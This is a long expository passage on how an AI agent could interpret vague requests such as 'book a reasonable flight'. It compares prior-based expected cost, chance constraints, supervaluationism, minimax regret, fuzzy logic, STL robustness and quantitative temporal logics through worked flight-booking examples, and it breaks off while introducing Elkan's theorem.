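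Linguists have not settled on this model. The *practical introduction* notes that it is an open question whether the literal or the pragmatic listener infers the threshold, and Qing and Franke (2014) start instead from which uses of a word would be best for speakers. For booking flights, a bigger limitation is that the inferred cutoff depends on which journeys are common. If every journey on the route took three times as long, the most probable cutoff would rise from 6 hours to 18. That suits "long for this route", but a user who has to be at a meeting by noon has a limit that doesn't change with typical journey times. The friend was also describing a journey already made, while a user asking for a reasonable flight hasn't yet seen the options.

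### Booking a flight with an unknown cutoff

An agent can skip the model of conversation and start from probabilities for this user's cutoff. If the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 10 hours, Flight B is reasonable with probability (10 − 6) / (10 − 5), or 0.8, the chance that the cutoff is at least 6. Flight C, at three hours, is certainly reasonable.

The agent also needs to know how bad a mistake would be. Let £*L* be the cost to the user of an unreasonable journey, or in other words the most they would pay to avoid one. The expected cost of a flight is its price plus *L* times the probability that it is unreasonable:

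- Flight B: 110 + 0.2*L*
- Flight C: 150

Flight B is better if 0.2*L* is less than £40, which means *L* is less than £200. Someone on holiday might pay £100 to avoid an unreasonable journey, which gives B an expected cost of £130. For someone with a job interview that afternoon, *L* might be £500, and B's expected cost would be £210.

Treating the limit as unknown removes the sudden jump that made exact limits look arbitrary. Under a fixed limit of 6 hours, one extra minute would disqualify flight B. With an estimated limit, that minute lowers the chance that B is reasonable by 1 in 300, which adds about 33p to the expected cost if *L* is £100. The decision still changes when *L* reaches £200, but most users need only a rough idea of *L*.

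The same calculation can favour flight A, which costs £60 and takes fifteen hours. That length is unreasonable under every possible cutoff, so the flight's expected cost is £60 + *L*, which is less than B's whenever *L* is below £62.50. The agent would then book a flight that certainly breaks the user's request. One remedy is to exclude clearly unreasonable flights before comparing costs. Another is to make *L* grow with the length of the journey, because under a fixed *L* the penalty for one minute over the limit is the same as for five hours over.

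The user's choices can improve the estimate. Suppose the user once turned down an eight-hour flight as too long. This narrows the range to between 5 and 8 hours, so the chance that B is reasonable falls to two in three, and B is better than C only if *L* is under £120. If the user had instead called a seven-hour journey reasonable, B would certainly qualify. In practice the evidence is weaker, because a user who refuses a flight without comment may have disliked the price or the departure time.

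*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses an ideal assistant of this kind as a standard for judging language models. The assistant recommends flights over several rounds to a user whose preferences it can't observe, and its estimate after each round becomes the prior for the next. Users' wording is also evidence of their preferences, and *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) infers preferences from it in a flight-booking game. The researchers assigned the players' preferences, so the game shows little about what real travellers want. An agent can also ask users what they prefer. The assistant in *Value of Information* (2026) does this with multiple-choice questions about one preference at a time.

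### What a program can check

A program can't check that flight B is within an unknown limit, but it can check a bound on the risk. The specification might require that the chance of an unreasonable journey be at most δ. With the cutoff spread evenly from 5 to 10 hours, this is the same as requiring

- time(*p*) ≤ 5 + 5δ hours.

Flight B passes if δ is 0.2, which sets the maximum journey time at exactly 6 hours, but fails if δ is 0.1, which sets it at 5 hours 30 minutes. Robot planners use the same method on a larger scale. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (2026) turns conditions about risk into exact functions of the robot's beliefs about its situation, so a planner can handle them like any other condition.

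The method therefore still has an exact cutoff, and someone has to choose δ. Choosing δ is still better than choosing 7 hours directly, because δ expresses how much risk the user will take, and the same δ can apply to journey times, hotel noise and anything else with a prior.

*Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (2019) considers a robot with several candidate specifications and a probability for each. Its minimum regret criterion favours the plan with the highest average satisfaction across the candidates. Its chance-constrained criterion keeps the most probable candidates until their total probability reaches 1 − δ. For the full request, "the cheapest reasonable flight", B has a 0.8 chance of being the correct answer and C has a 0.2 chance. Minimum regret selects B, but no flight is 90% certain to be correct. To use a 90% bound, the agent would have to apply it to "reasonable"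 alone and then take the cheapest flight that passes, which is C.

When several cases depend on the same cutoff, their probabilities also can't be multiplied as if the cases were independent. If the agent books ten six-hour flights for the same user on similar trips, and the user's limit stays the same, either all ten are reasonable or none are. The chance that all ten are reasonable is therefore 0.8, the same as for one flight. A checker that treated the trips as independent would raise 0.8 to the tenth power and report about 0.11.

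The most serious weakness is the prior. A proof that flight B has at most a 20% chance of being unreasonable assumes that the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 10 hours. If this user's cutoff is really equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 7 hours, the chance is 50%, even though the proof is still valid. Someone who invents a prior is still making an arbitrary choice, but about the probabilities instead of the limit.

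An agent that can't justify a single prior can plan for the worst of several. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, looking for a strategy that performs well when a robot faces both uncertainty with known probabilities and uncertainty without them. In the flight example, an agent that allows for both ranges can guarantee only a 50% chance that B is reasonable, and a user who wants better odds would have to pay for flight C.

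## Accepting only what holds on every acceptable reading

A more cautious agent needs only the range of possible cutoffs, here 5 to 10 hours, and no prior over them. It relies on a statement only if the statement is true for every cutoff in that range.

This policy comes from *supervaluationism*, a theory of vagueness that the philosopher Kit Fine defended in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). Fine thinks of vagueness as a gap in a word's meaning. One of his examples is an invented word for numbers, "nice", with two rules: a number above 15 is nice, and a number below 13 is not. The rules leave 13, 14 and 15 open, and one can complete them in several ways without breaking either. Each completion is an acceptable reading. A statement is then

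- true if it is true on every acceptable reading,
- false if it is false on every acceptable reading, and
- neither true nor false if the readings disagree.

So "16 is nice" is true, while "14 is nice" is neither true nor false. Fine calls this a principle of "non-pedantry", because "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means". A three-hour journey is reasonable whether the cutoff is five hours or nine, so a traveller can call it reasonable without choosing a cutoff.

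### Links between borderline statements

Fine imagines a blob whose colour is on the border between pink and red, and whose size is on the border of small. "The blob is pink and small" is neither true nor false, because some acceptable readings of the two words make the blob both and others do not. But "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no acceptable reading lets one shade be both colours. Each statement combines two borderline claims, but only the first is itself borderline, so knowing that the parts of a statement are borderline is not enough to determine whether the whole is.

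Fine calls these logical links *penumbral connections*, after the penumbra, the band of borderline cases around a vague word. Some involve a single word. If a man is bald, so is anyone with fewer hairs, and if a seven-hour journey is reasonable, so is a six-hour journey for the same trip. Others connect different words, such as "pink" and "red", or "reasonable" and "too long". A program that stores only "true", "false" or "unclear" for each statement loses all these connections.

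The theory also has an answer to the sorites argument. Every reading has a last reasonable minute, so "each step of the argument holds" is false on every reading, and the theory counts it as false. But the step that fails differs between readings, so no particular step is false on all of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supervaluationists accept that there is some cutoff but deny that any particular minute is truly the cutoff. Epistemicists believe that a particular minute is the cutoff but that nobody can find out which.

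### Checking a whole range of cutoffs

To turn the theory into a procedure, someone writes the condition with the cutoff as a variable, *t*, and gives the solver the range 5 ≤ *t* ≤ 10. The check then takes up to two searches:

1. The solver looks for a cutoff in the range at which the plan fails. If there is none, the plan passes on every reading.
2. If the first search finds one, the solver looks for a cutoff at which the plan passes. If there is none, the plan fails on every reading. If there is one, the plan passes on some readings and fails on others.

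Flight B is reasonable if 6 ≤ *t*. The first search might return 5.5, a cutoff at which B fails, and the second might return 8, at which B passes, so the verdict is "some". For flight C, a failure would need a cutoff that is at least 5 and also below 3. The solver can derive from the inequalities that no such cutoff exists, so it doesn't have to test infinitely many cutoffs one by one.

A program has to check a statement with several parts as a whole, using the same cutoff for every part. Suppose it checks "B is the cheapest reasonable flight" and "C is the cheapest reasonable flight" separately and gets "some" for both. Those two results don't show that C is the cheapest reasonable flight on exactly the readings where B isn't.

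AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a commercial checker with three similar verdicts. It tests a chatbot's answers against a company's rules. Language models first translate the text into logic, and can make mistakes. A solver that combines logic with arithmetic then checks the result. The verdict is VALID if the rules prove the answer, INVALID if they contradict it, and SATISFIABLE if the answer could be true or false. For SATISFIABLE, the checker also returns one scenario in which the answer is true and one in which it is false.

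One sample rule gives parental leave to full-time employees who have worked for more than 12 months. If someone with 18 months' service asks about leave without mentioning their hours, "you are eligible" is true if they work full time but can be false if they work part time. AWS suggests adding the missing condition to the answer, asking the user about it, or giving the answer with a caveat. The same kind of solver could treat the cutoff for "reasonable" as one more unknown. But the employee can look up their hours, whereas a traveller may have no cutoff to look up.

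### When the search becomes expensive

With one vague word, the search takes little computation, because the result can change only where the cutoff crosses a listed flight's journey time. Here that happens only at 6 hours, so testing one cutoff on each side covers the whole range.

Testing only the two ends of the range saves effort and works for "flight B is reasonable", because raising the cutoff never makes a reasonable journey unreasonable, but it can fail for "the cheapest reasonable flight". Suppose the search had also returned a flight E, at £90 and eight hours. The answer would be C at a cutoff of 5 hours, B from 6 hours to just under 8, and E at 10, so testing only the ends would wrongly rule B out.

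Each additional vague word multiplies the number of combinations, so ten words with five distinguishable cutoffs each produce nearly ten million. Solvers can usually discard large groups of combinations at once, but in the worst case the time they need grows exponentially with the number of words. Sums and comparisons are easy for solvers, but equations that multiply unknowns together are hard, and no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a whole-number solution. AWS's checker returns TOO_COMPLEX when an input exceeds its capacity, and its documentation recommends using fewer variables and avoiding exponents and irrational numbers.

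Finding a plan is harder than checking one. The solver must find a single plan that passes on every reading, so each candidate may need its own search for a reading on which it fails.

### The four flights

The table applies the check to the four original flights. "The answer" means the cheapest reasonable flight.

| Statement | Cutoff from 5 to just under 6 hours | Cutoff from 6 to 10 hours | True on |
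|---|---|---|---|
| A is reasonable | false | false | no reading |
| B is reasonable | false | true | some readings |
| C is reasonable | true | true | every reading |
| D is the answer | false | false | no reading |
| B is the answer | false | true | some readings |
| C is the answer | true | false | some readings |
| The answer is B or C | true | true | every reading |
| The answer costs at most £150 | true | true | every reading |

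The agent can therefore drop A and D without asking the user or estimating probabilities. If it does ask, it can offer two real flights. From the last row, the user can also authorise a payment of up to £150 before anyone has decided what "reasonable" means.

The agent still has to book either B or C, but neither "the answer is B" nor "the answer is C" is true on every reading. It could look for the cheapest flight that is reasonable on every reading, which is C, but that amounts to choosing a cutoff of 5 hours, the strictest reading of "reasonable", which the user didn't ask for.

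Strictness makes more sense for a prohibition such as "don't bother them". An agent could send only messages that would bother nobody on every acceptable reading of "bother". It would send a calendar invitation but not a second reminder, at the risk that somebody forgets the meeting.

### Breaking the tie with minimax regret

Decision theory offers a way to choose between B and C without probabilities. The *regret* of a flight on a given reading is how much more it costs the user than the best flight on that reading. *Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. (The "minimum regret" criterion for robots in *Planning With Uncertain Specifications* is different, since it uses an average.)

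As before, let £*L* be the most the user would pay to avoid an unreasonable journey. If the cutoff is below 6 hours, B costs the user 110 + *L* and C costs 150. If it is 6 hours or more, B costs 110 and C still costs 150. For *L* above £40, the regrets in pounds are:

| Flight | Cutoff below 6 hours | Cutoff of 6 hours or more | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | *L* − 40 | 0 | *L* − 40 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 |

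C has the smaller maximum when *L* − 40 is more than 40, so the rule picks B if *L* is below £80 and C if it is above. (If *L* is £40 or less, B is never the worse choice.) The user doesn't need an exact figure for *L*. If they know only that it is between £100 and £300, the rule still picks C.

Minimax regret is more cautious than the earlier calculation with evenly spread cutoffs, which favoured B up to £200. It switches at the same point as an agent that gives B a 50% chance of being reasonable, even though B is reasonable over four-fifths of the range. Extending the range to 14 hours would not change that point. Minimax regret suits a user who has no idea which cutoffs are likely, but if the user has some idea, it ignores that information.

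As with expected costs, the agent has to remove flight A before applying the rule. At *L* = £70, B's largest regret is £30 and C's is £40, so the rule selects B. If A stays in the comparison, it becomes the cheapest option on the strict readings, at £60 + £70 = £130, and B's largest regret rises to £50. A then ranks first, with a largest regret of £20, and C ranks above B even though neither flight has changed.

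### Where does the range begin?

The method replaces one sharp cutoff with two, at 5 and 10 hours. But if "reasonable" has no exact boundary, "clearly reasonable" doesn't seem to have one either. Philosophers call this *higher-order vagueness*, where it can be unclear whether a case is borderline. Some deny that it exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their argument that ordinary speakers never talk about "borderline borderline cases", and the reply that such phrases are confusing but meaningful.

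Fine builds higher-order vagueness into the theory. Just as a vague word has several acceptable readings, there may be several acceptable sets of readings, several acceptable collections of those sets, and so on. A statement is true only if it holds on every acceptable choice at every level. Fine concedes that intuitions fail after two or three levels. Collins, in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders*, argues that Rosanna Keefe's later version of supervaluationism still fails to accommodate higher-order vagueness, and turns to fuzzy logic instead.

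A simpler remedy for an agent is to make the range too wide. Anything true at every cutoff from 4 to 12 hours is also true at every cutoff from 5 to 10, so widening the range can turn a firm verdict into "some" but can never produce a false proof. In the flight example, every verdict in the table would stay the same with a lower edge anywhere from 3 hours to just under 6 and an upper edge anywhere from 6 hours to just under 15. The exact edges would matter only if a flight's journey time fell close to one of them.

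### A true "or" with no true half

"The answer is B or C" is true on this theory, even though neither "the answer is B" nor "the answer is C" is true. Many people find that odd, since an "or" statement is normally true because one of its halves is true.

Fine replies with an example of ambiguity. John has gone to the river bank to fish, and someone says, "Either John went to the bank or he didn't." The sentence is true whichever kind of bank the speaker means. Yet "John went to the bank" is false if "bank" means the money kind, and "John didn't go to the bank" is false if it means the river kind, so neither half is true on both meanings. Critics answer that an ambiguous sentence has no truth value until someone settles its meaning. They would grant only that the either-or sentence *would* be true whichever meaning was settled on.

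Dorr (2005), in *Supervaluationism*, shows that it is hard to avoid the odd result that an "or" statement can be true when both halves are borderline. Most people agree that a patch on the border between red and pink can't be both. By a standard rule of logic, it follows that the patch is either not red or not pink, and both halves are borderline. Anyone who rejects the result has to give up either the rule or the judgement that the patch can't be both colours.

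An agent can accept the critics' weaker version, "Whichever cutoff you choose, the answer will be B or C." This conditional claim involves no unusual theory of truth, and it justifies dropping A and D just as well.

The theory can lead programmers into a logical error. Cobreros (2011), in *Supervaluationism and Classical Logic*, notes that supervaluationist logic agrees with classical logic about what follows from what, until the language includes a word like "definitely". Suppose a program has a rule for inferring "definitely X" from any statement X. If the answer is flight B or flight C, the program could infer that if it is B then it is definitely B, and that if it is C then it is definitely C. It would conclude that one of the two flights is definitely the answer, which the table shows to be false. A safer design applies "true on every reading" only to finished results and keeps it out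 of the rules.

Fine has since abandoned supervaluationism and now treats vagueness as a feature of a whole range of cases, not of any single case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he rejects the combined claim that every item in a sorites series either fits the word or doesn't, because that claim implies a sharp cutoff. Each reading in the flight check draws a sharp cutoff of this kind. That may be a fault in a theory of what "reasonable" means, but it matters less for booking, where the agent has to sort the flights into those it may buy and those it may not.

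### When little is provable

As the range widens, fewer statements hold on every reading in it. If the upper edge moves to 15 hours, A becomes the answer on some readings and the agent can rule out only D. If the lower edge falls below 3 hours, the agent can't prove that a reasonable flight exists. A request with several vague words may leave dozens of plans, each acceptable on some readings but not others.

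More information from the user helps, and it never undoes earlier work as long as it only narrows the range. Fine requires any theory of vagueness to preserve whatever was true before someone made a word more precise. For example, when the user refuses an eight-hour flight, the range narrows, and A and D are still ruled out. But if the user says that fifteen hours is acceptable at that price, the answer falls outside the range and the agent has to start again.

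*Quantitative supervaluationism* (Iacona and Iaquinto, 2025) proposes a way to compare statements that are true on only some readings. Each reading gets a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and a statement's score is the total weight of the readings on which it is true. With equal weights across the range, B scores 0.8 and C scores 0.2, as before. This method preserves the links between statements, because "the answer is B or C" still scores 1 and "B and C are both the answer" scores 0.

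They also prove that the conclusion of a valid argument falls short of 1 by no more than the sum of the premises' shortfalls, so two premises that each score 0.9 guarantee a conclusion of at least 0.8. An agent could use this limit to stop a chain of reasoning before too much doubt accumulates.

The weights may also let readings fade out gradually instead of stopping at 5 and 10 hours. Iacona and Iaquinto acknowledge that this doesn't solve higher-order vagueness, because the weights are exact numbers. Someone also has to supply the weights, which for an agent is as hard as choosing a prior.

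## Letting conditions be satisfied to a degree

On each of Iacona and Iaquinto's weighted readings, a six-hour journey is either reasonable or not. Fuzzy logicians instead treat it as a little less reasonable than a five-hour one, and a specification can record this as a *degree of satisfaction*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far the journey meets the condition.

### Fuzzy sets

An ordinary set either contains a thing or doesn't, which suits "flights under £100" better than "reasonable flights". In *Fuzzy Sets*, Zadeh (1965) defines a *fuzzy set* by a function that gives each thing a grade of membership from 0 to 1. One of his examples is the set of numbers much greater than 1, where 5 might get a grade of 0.01, 10 a grade of 0.2, and 100 a grade of 0.95. He calls such a description "precise, albeit subjective".

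Zadeh also extended the basic operations of logic to grades. If "reasonable" applies to a flight with grade *a* and "cheap" with grade *b*, then

- "not reasonable" gets 1 − *a*,
- "reasonable or cheap" gets the larger of *a* and *b*, and
- "reasonable and cheap" gets the smaller of *a* and *b*.

These rules agree with ordinary logic when every grade is 0 or 1, but so do other rules for "and". Zadeh mentions the product, *a* × *b*. Another common rule, named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, is max(0, *a* + *b* − 1). It starts at 1 and subtracts the amount by which each grade falls short of 1, stopping at 0. The three rules for "and" can give different results only when both grades lie strictly between 0 and 1.

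In fuzzy logic, a six-hour journey can be reasonable to degree 0.8 even when everyone knows all the facts about the journey and the user. This grade is not a probability, and Zadeh describes fuzzy sets as "completely nonstatistical in nature". When an agent instead estimates a user's hidden limit, 0.8 is the chance that the limit is at least six hours, and the agent could turn out to be wrong.

Degrees of truth fit the idea behind the sorites argument that a single minute can't matter much. In *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008), the philosopher Nicholas Smith proposes that a word is vague if, whenever two things are very close in the relevant respects, the word is almost equally true of both. Suppose reasonableness falls evenly from 1 at 5 hours to 0 at 10 hours, so that each extra minute takes away 1/300. In Łukasiewicz's logic, an "if" statement whose second half is less true than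 its first falls short of full truth by the difference. "If 400 minutes is reasonable, so is 401" is therefore 299/300 true. Each such step can lose another 1/300, so after 300 steps the argument no longer guarantees that its conclusion is true to any degree.

### Scoring the four flights

*Decision-Making in a Fuzzy Environment* (Bellman and Zadeh, 1970) uses fuzzy sets to define a rule for making decisions. Both goals and constraints can have blurred boundaries, as in a requirement that a cost "should not be substantially higher than" some figure. The rule joins all the goals and constraints with "and" and chooses the option with the highest combined grade.

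For the flight request, keep the same straight line for reasonableness, and let cheapness fall from 1 at £60 to 0 at £310. Between those points,

- reasonable(*p*) = (10 − time(*p*)) / 5, and
- cheap(*p*) = (310 − price(*p*)) / 250.

| Flight | Reasonable | Cheap | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (£60, 15 hours) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (£110, 6 hours) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
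| C (£150, 3 hours) | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| D (£290, 3 hours) | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Flight B ranks first under the minimum, the product gives a tie, and C ranks first under the Łukasiewicz version. The curves are the same in all three columns, so the choice of flight depends on what "and" means, which few people would think to ask the user.

Under the minimum, a flight's score is that of its worst feature. B wins because each of its two faults is smaller than C's one. The Łukasiewicz version adds the faults together, so C wins, because its single shortfall of 0.36 is less than B's two shortfalls of 0.2 combined. In this example, it gives the same ranking as the expected-cost calculation with *L*, the cost of an unreasonable journey, set at £250. That figure is the width of the cheapness curve, from £60 to £310, so whoever drew the curve also put a price on an unreasonable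 journey, perhaps without realising it.

Probability offers another way to compare the three rules. Elkan (1994) points out in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* that if two things have probabilities *a* and *b*, the probability of both can lie anywhere from the Łukasiewicz value to the minimum, and it equals the product if the two are independent. Someone who treats grades as probabilities can therefore choose a rule based on how the two conditions are related, but a fuzzy logician who insists that grades are something else needs a different reason for choosing one.

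One argument for the minimum is that repeating a condition doesn't change it. If a specification includes "reasonable" twice by mistake, the product lowers B to 0.512 and leaves C at 0.64, so C wins because of the duplicate. But the minimum ignores some improvements. A six-hour flight at £60 would score 0.8, the same as flight B at £110, so an agent using the minimum alone would have no reason to save the user £50. The designer could break such ties by comparing the other grade.

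There may be no single right rule. In a reply published alongside Elkan's article, Chandrasekaran says that when he and his colleagues built programs for medical diagnosis, they found that experts combined evidence differently depending on the disease and the goal. The researchers stopped looking for one formula and recorded how the experts combined evidence in each case. Their subject was uncertain evidence, but travellers could well differ in the same way. One may want to avoid any serious fault, while another may accept a bad departure time if everything else is good.

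Flight A gets a grade of 0 under every rule because it isn't reasonable at all, so the agent doesn't have to remove it beforehand, which it had to do when it compared expected costs or regrets. A program can also check the choice exactly by confirming that no other flight on the list has a higher grade.

This check needs no cutoff, but it replaces "cheapest", which was precise, with "cheap to a degree". The rule also picks a flight from any list that has a usable one, however poor. To keep "cheapest" exact, or to refuse bad flights, someone has to set a minimum grade. Requiring a grade of at least 0.7 for "reasonable" is the same as setting a limit of 6 hours 30 minutes.

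### Softening a strict requirement

Engineers also use degrees to loosen requirements that are too strict. Jon Whittle and colleagues designed *RELAX*, a requirements language for systems that have to adapt while they run. One of their examples is an office that copies Alice's list of business contacts to all her devices when she arrives, and again every 30 minutes. If the network fails, copying can't follow that schedule. Engineers can't list every possible failure and how to handle it, but they can write that copying shall happen "AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO 30 minute intervals", which lets the system adapt in whatever way works.

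The designers define these operators in a fuzzy logic of events over time:

| Operator | How the grade behaves |
|---|---|
| AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE | 1 if the event happens at once, then falling with delay |
| AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO (a frequency or quantity) | 1 at the target, falling on both sides |
| AS MANY AS POSSIBLE | 0 for none, rising with the number |
| AS FEW AS POSSIBLE | 1 for none, falling as the number rises |

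They explain why probability would not serve the same purpose. A probability distribution could show how likely the copying is to happen at each moment, but not whether a given moment is early enough.

Before softening a requirement, the engineer asks whether it must always hold. One that must stays strict, and the designers call it an *invariant*. Otherwise, the engineer records what could get in the way, which sensors would detect it, and which other requirements would become harder to meet. For the request "Arrange the meeting, but don't bother them", this could produce two invariants (the invitation goes out, and nobody's phone rings at night) and one softened requirement (send as few reminders as possible). If the system ran short of options, it would drop a reminder before breaking an invariant.

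Separating the two kinds of requirement is useful even without the fuzzy logic. The operators fix where each curve peaks and which way it slopes, but not how steeply, so a checker has little to check. For a smart-home fridge that detects 8 of its 10 food packages, for instance, the designers give the grade only as "close to but a little less than 1". The grade for "as early as possible" falls towards 0 but never reaches it, so copying the contacts a year late still satisfies the requirement slightly. To reject such a delay, the engineer has to draw the curve and choose a minimum acceptable grade.

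### Distance from a limit

Another approach keeps the limit exact and measures how far behaviour is from it. *Signal temporal logic*, the target language of ClarifySTL, expresses conditions on measurements such as a car's speed. A basic check returns only whether the condition is met. *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) builds on work by Fainekos and Pappas to show how to also compute a number called *robustness*.

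For a single limit, robustness is the measurement's distance from the limit, and it is negative if the measurement is on the wrong side. "And" takes the smaller of two robustness values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. For a condition that must hold throughout, robustness is its lowest robustness at any time.

Suppose the user has approved "at most 3 messages a day" as the meaning of "don't bother them", and the agent sends 1, 2 and 5 messages on three days.

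| Day | Messages | Distance to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 − 5 = −2 |

The limit applies every day, so the robustness of the whole record is the lowest of these values, −2. The agent broke the rule, exceeding the limit by two messages on its worst day. If it had sent two of the third day's messages on the first day instead, the record would have been 3, 2, 3, with a robustness of 0.

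Donzé and colleagues give two guarantees about robustness. First, the behaviour meets the condition if its robustness is positive and breaks it if its robustness is negative. (At exactly 0, a program has to check the condition itself. For example, "at most 3" allows 3.) Second, if a record passes, any other record that differs from it at every moment by less than the first record's robustness also passes. A record of 1, 1, 0 has a robustness of 2, so the agent could have sent one extra message every day and stayed within the limit. Computing robustness takes time proportional to the length of the record, which makes it practical to monitor an agent while it works.

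The score depends only on the worst moment, so it doesn't reflect how long a condition was violated. With a limit of three messages a day, daily counts of 0, 0, 5 and 5, 5, 5 both score −2, though three days of too many messages are surely worse than one. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator that totals the time a condition holds and compares it with a threshold, so a user could allow, say, at most one day a month with more than three messages.

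Robustness also depends on units. If the specification limits both the number of messages and their length in words, taking the minimum means comparing a distance in messages with a distance in words. Measuring length in characters instead of words can change the robustness, but never whether the agent passed.

Robustness separates near misses from gross violations, and a planner can use it to move a failing plan closer to one that passes. But the limit of 3 is still an ordinary cutoff, so robustness doesn't make the definition of "bother" any less arbitrary.

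### Grading behaviour over time

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a standard language for stating requirements about sequences of events, such as "every question eventually gets an answer". In LTL, a sequence fully satisfies this requirement whether the answers take a minute or a year. *Formally Reasoning About Quality* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) extends LTL so that each sequence gets a value from 0 to 1 for how well it satisfies the requirement.

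The logic LTL[F] lets the person writing the specification combine conditions using any functions that take and return values from 0 to 1. In one example, a system should grant each request immediately and keep the grant in force for two steps. The specification gives a weight of 3/4 to a grant in the first step and 1/4 to a grant in the second. A system that always meets both conditions scores 1. If its grants come immediately but last only one step, it scores 3/4, and if they come a step late, it scores 1/4.

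Such functions can also give a lower value when a condition is satisfied only because nothing happened. An agent can fully satisfy "don't bother them" by never contacting anyone. *High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments* (2016) gives a similar example, in which the value is at most 1/4 if no request ever arrives, even though the system then has nothing to get wrong. A specification for arranging meetings could likewise cap the value for an agent that sends no invitation.

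Almagor and colleagues handle delay with a second logic, which uses *discounting* to give an event less value the longer it takes to happen. If an answer's value halves with each day of delay, an answer after three days is worth 0.125 and one after four days is worth 0.0625. Requiring a value of at least 0.1 therefore means requiring an answer within three days.

How much a computer can work out depends on which of these features the specification uses.

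| Specification | What a computer can do |
|---|---|
| LTL[F] | Find the value a system guarantees, or build a system from the specification, in the same complexity classes as for ordinary LTL |
| LTL with discounting | Decide whether a system always reaches a given value, and approximate the guaranteed value as closely as required |
| LTL with discounting and averaging | No algorithm can check every system against every specification |

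LTL[F] stays manageable because any one formula has only finitely many possible values, so a program can translate it into ordinary yes-or-no automata. The complexity result assumes that the functions are easy to compute. Checking can still be slow even though it is in the same complexity class as for ordinary LTL, because that problem is PSPACE-complete and all known methods for such problems can take exponential time. With the usual exponential discounting, checking whether a system always reaches a given value is also PSPACE-complete.

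The last row is a problem for soft preferences such as wanting answers that are both quick and thorough, when the user would trade some of one for the other. Expressing this seems to require a discount for delay and an average of the two qualities, but adding the average to even one discounting function makes checking undecidable in general. A designer can avoid this by setting a maximum delay and grading the steps before it separately, as in LTL[F], or by multiplying values by constants instead of averaging them, which keeps checking decidable.

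### Half-true contradictions

Under Zadeh's rules, "flight B is reasonable" is true to degree 0.8 and "flight B is not reasonable" to degree 0.2, so "flight B is reasonable and not reasonable" is true to degree 0.2. For a journey of seven and a half hours, the same contradiction is half true. Fine and the philosopher Hans Kamp objected in 1975 that a contradiction shouldn't be true to any degree.

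Defining "and" differently doesn't solve the problem. At seven and a half hours, "reasonable" and "not reasonable" both have a degree of 0.5. A rule that uses only the two numbers must give "reasonable and not reasonable" the same result as "reasonable and reasonable". The contradiction should get 0 and the repetition should get 0.5, so any such rule gets at least one of them wrong. The Łukasiewicz version gives 0 to both. This is a simple case of the penumbral connections between statements, which numbers alone don't preserve.

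The fault could matter in practice. Suppose a company's policy tells an agent to book a certain flight if it is reasonable, and a later addition tells it to cancel the booking in the same circumstances. A conflict checker based on ordinary logic would report that no action can satisfy both instructions. One based on fuzzy logic might accept a plan that counts as half booking the flight and so scores 0.5 on each.

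De Silva and Attikiouzel argue for the objection with an example in another reply to Elkan. A plane has crashed, and nobody knows whether John Doe survived. If "John Doe is alive" gets 0.5, fuzzy logic makes it half true that he is both dead and alive. Dubois, Prade and Smets, replying to Elkan in the same issue, answer this example by distinguishing uncertainty from partial truth. John Doe is either alive or dead and we don't know which, so 0.5 would measure our uncertainty, and fuzzy logic isn't meant to combine numbers of that sort. It applies to statements that are partly true even when we know everything. A man 1.75 metres tall might be neither completely tall nor completely not tall, and they accept that "he is tall" and "he is not tall" can each be true to degree 0.5.

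That leaves the seven-and-a-half-hour journey, and defenders of degrees have dealt with it in three ways.

The logician Petr Hájek built fuzzy logic systems with two kinds of "and". In the Łukasiewicz version, the strong "and" gives every contradiction the value 0, while the weak "and" takes the minimum of the two values, so repeating a condition doesn't change the result. A specification can use both without inconsistency, picking whichever suits each sentence. But the English word "and" doesn't show which one the user meant, so the translator has another choice to make.

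Smith accepts that contradictions can be up to half true. To limit their effect on reasoning, he counts an argument as valid if its conclusion is at least half true whenever its premises are all more than half true, and he shows that exactly the arguments of classical logic pass this test. Dubois, Prade and Smets report a related result by R. C. T. Lee about *resolution*, a rule that many automated provers use to combine two statements into a new one. If both starting statements are more than half true, the new statement is at least as true as the less true of the two. An ordinary prover is therefore safe to use on fuzzy premises above 0.5, but this guarantee doesn't cover premises at or below 0.5.

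On the philosopher Dorothy Edgington's account, the degree of "P and Q" is the degree of P multiplied by the degree Q would have if we decided to count P as true. The degrees of P and Q alone therefore don't determine the degree of "P and Q". If we count flight B as reasonable, "B is not reasonable" drops to 0, so "B is reasonable and B is not reasonable" also has degree 0. "B is reasonable and B is reasonable" has the same degree as "B is reasonable", as it should.

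For flight B, Edgington's rule gives 0.64 if counting six hours as reasonable has no bearing on whether £110 is cheap. If the two standards go together, perhaps because the traveller is easy-going about both, the value can be as high as 0.8. The rule seems the best answer to the objection, but it requires someone to say how the conditions are linked. It also makes degrees obey the laws of probability, so for choosing a flight they behave much like the estimated chances or weighted readings they were meant to replace.

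### Elkan's theorem

Elkan also tried to show that fuzzy logic is self-defeating. He assumed Zadeh's rules for "and", "or" and "not", and that logically equivalent statements must have the same degree of truth. From these assumptions he proved that any two statements have either equal degrees or degrees that add up to 1, so a whole language could have at most two truth values.

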